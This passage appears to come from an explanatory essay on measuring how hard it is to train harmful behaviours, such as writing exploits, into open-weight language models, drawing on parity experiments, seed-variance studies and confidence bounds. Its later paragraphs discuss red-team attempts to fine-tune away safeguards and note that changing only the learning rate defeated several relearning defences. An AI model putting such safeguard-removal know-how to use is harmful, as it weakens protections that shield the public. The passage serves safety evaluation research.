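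In experiments on this bottleneck, small transformers were trained on tasks in which each output bit was the parity of a subset of the input bits. The loss fell in steps, one each time the model learned which input bits an output depended on. The models could always learn very small or very large subsets, but with 32 input bits they failed on subsets of medium size. When there were 16 input bits and each output depended on three, adding the correct pattern to the attention scores made the task learnable almost instantly. Here too, a little prior information removed most of the difficulty.

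Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used many more seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, training hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, models that could do the longer sums and models that could not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but a plot with one run per size would show a sudden jump at a size that depends on the seed.

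They could not afford to pretrain large models many times, so they took finished Qwen2.5 language models, randomised the final attention layer and the output layer, and continued training 80 copies. The training data mixed news articles with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. For the model with half a billion parameters, the outcome depended on the mix:

- With 5% MMLU data, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format.
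- With 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing.
- With more than 20%, all 80 performed at about the level of guessing or better.

The model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded consistently at 10%. The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers, so they did not come only from counting answers as right or wrong. But the experiment mainly tested whether models relearn an answer format, and the copies shared all their other pretrained layers, so independent pretraining runs might vary more.

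Results of this kind let us measure how unlikely a behaviour is to be learned. If none of n independent runs learns it, the chance that a run under the same conditions would learn it is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The exact limit is 3.7% for 80 runs and 26% for ten, so ten failures are compatible with a one-in-four chance of success. A developer who pretrains one frontier model can't get even that much evidence at full scale. Small models are a risky substitute, because larger models succeeded more often in both studies.

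An alternative is to design an optimiser whose outcomes have a known distribution. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for work on such a method, called Energy Conserving Descent. They plan to test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether its predictability helps steer training towards aligned solutions. Even if they knew the distribution over weights, they would need to find out how much probability it assigns to harmful models.

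### Why nobody can compute the leap of a real behaviour

A developer can't calculate the leap or the information exponent of a behaviour such as writing software exploits, because the calculation needs an explicit formula for the correct output and none exists. A vulnerability may allow many different exploits, and a model can reach each one through different sequences of text.

She would also need a set of orthogonal functions to expand the formula in. Hermite polynomials work for Gaussian inputs, and products of bits work for independent random bits. The words in a program or a sentence depend strongly on one another, so products of them are not orthogonal, and the degree of a term no longer indicates how hard it is to find.

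Pretraining changes a target's leap, which counts new coordinates, because what is new depends on what the model already represents. The product x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 4 for an untrained network. If a pretrained model already has one feature equal to x₁x₂x₃ and another equal to x₄, the same target is a product of two known features, and learning it may need no search through the original inputs. To determine the leap for a pretrained model, a developer would therefore need a complete list of its features, including those it does not currently use.

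Measuring the leap from data is no easier in general. For a target on 1,000 random bits, showing that SGD has to find at least four bits at once means ruling out terms in about 167 million products of up to three bits, which is feasible. Showing that it has to find at least seven means checking more than 10¹⁵ products, and even a small coefficient on one of them could give SGD an easier route to the target. Checking them all takes about as large a search as the one that is supposed to make the target hard.

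Abbe and colleagues expect their conjecture about the leap to extend beyond fully connected networks if the initial weights are regular enough, a condition meant to exclude networks built to run another algorithm. Pretrained weights are not built to do that, but they contain a lot of structure, and nobody has a test for whether they count as regular.

### Measurements in place of proofs

Without a theorem, a developer can try to train the behaviour and measure how much training it takes. For example, they can fine-tune for a limited time, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. This works reasonably well if progress is smooth, but it can fail badly if the curve is fitted before a sudden transition.

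For example, in the informed start from the beginning of this section, with k = 4 and a starting overlap of 0.1, the neuron finds its target in about 50 units of time. The loss is 0.01% below its maximum at the start and 0.04% below it after 25 units. Extending a straight line through these points gives about 40,000 units as the time needed to halve the loss, but the true time is about 50. A curve of the correct shape would give a much better estimate, but the developer would have to know k to choose it, and noise would easily hide such a small change in the loss.

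Another approach is to give skilled people a fixed budget of time and computation and ask them to train the behaviour by any method they like. They can write intermediate steps, sort the data, change the optimiser and combine fine-tuning with prompting, so their attempts cover many of the departures from theory described above. If they succeed, the budget is an upper limit on the time and computation needed, which is enough to refute a claim that the behaviour is hard to train.

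If the team fails, the result covers only the methods it tried. The limit of about 3/n applies to further attempts of the same kind. It doesn't cover a new method, which isn't a random draw from the old ones. In the relearning experiments, changing only the learning rate defeated several defences. The result also depends on the team's skill, and a company that wants to release a model has little incentive to hire the people most likely to break its safeguards.

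A failed attempt is more useful if the team also shows that its methods work elsewhere. For example, it could train a harmless skill of similar difficulty, or remove the safeguard from an older model with a known weakness. Success on these tasks would make it less likely that the failure came from poor settings, but it would not establish the least training other methods would need. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely, so its developer would have to repeat the attempts whenever a better training method appeared. If an attempt then succeeded, the developer could not withdraw the copies already downloaded.
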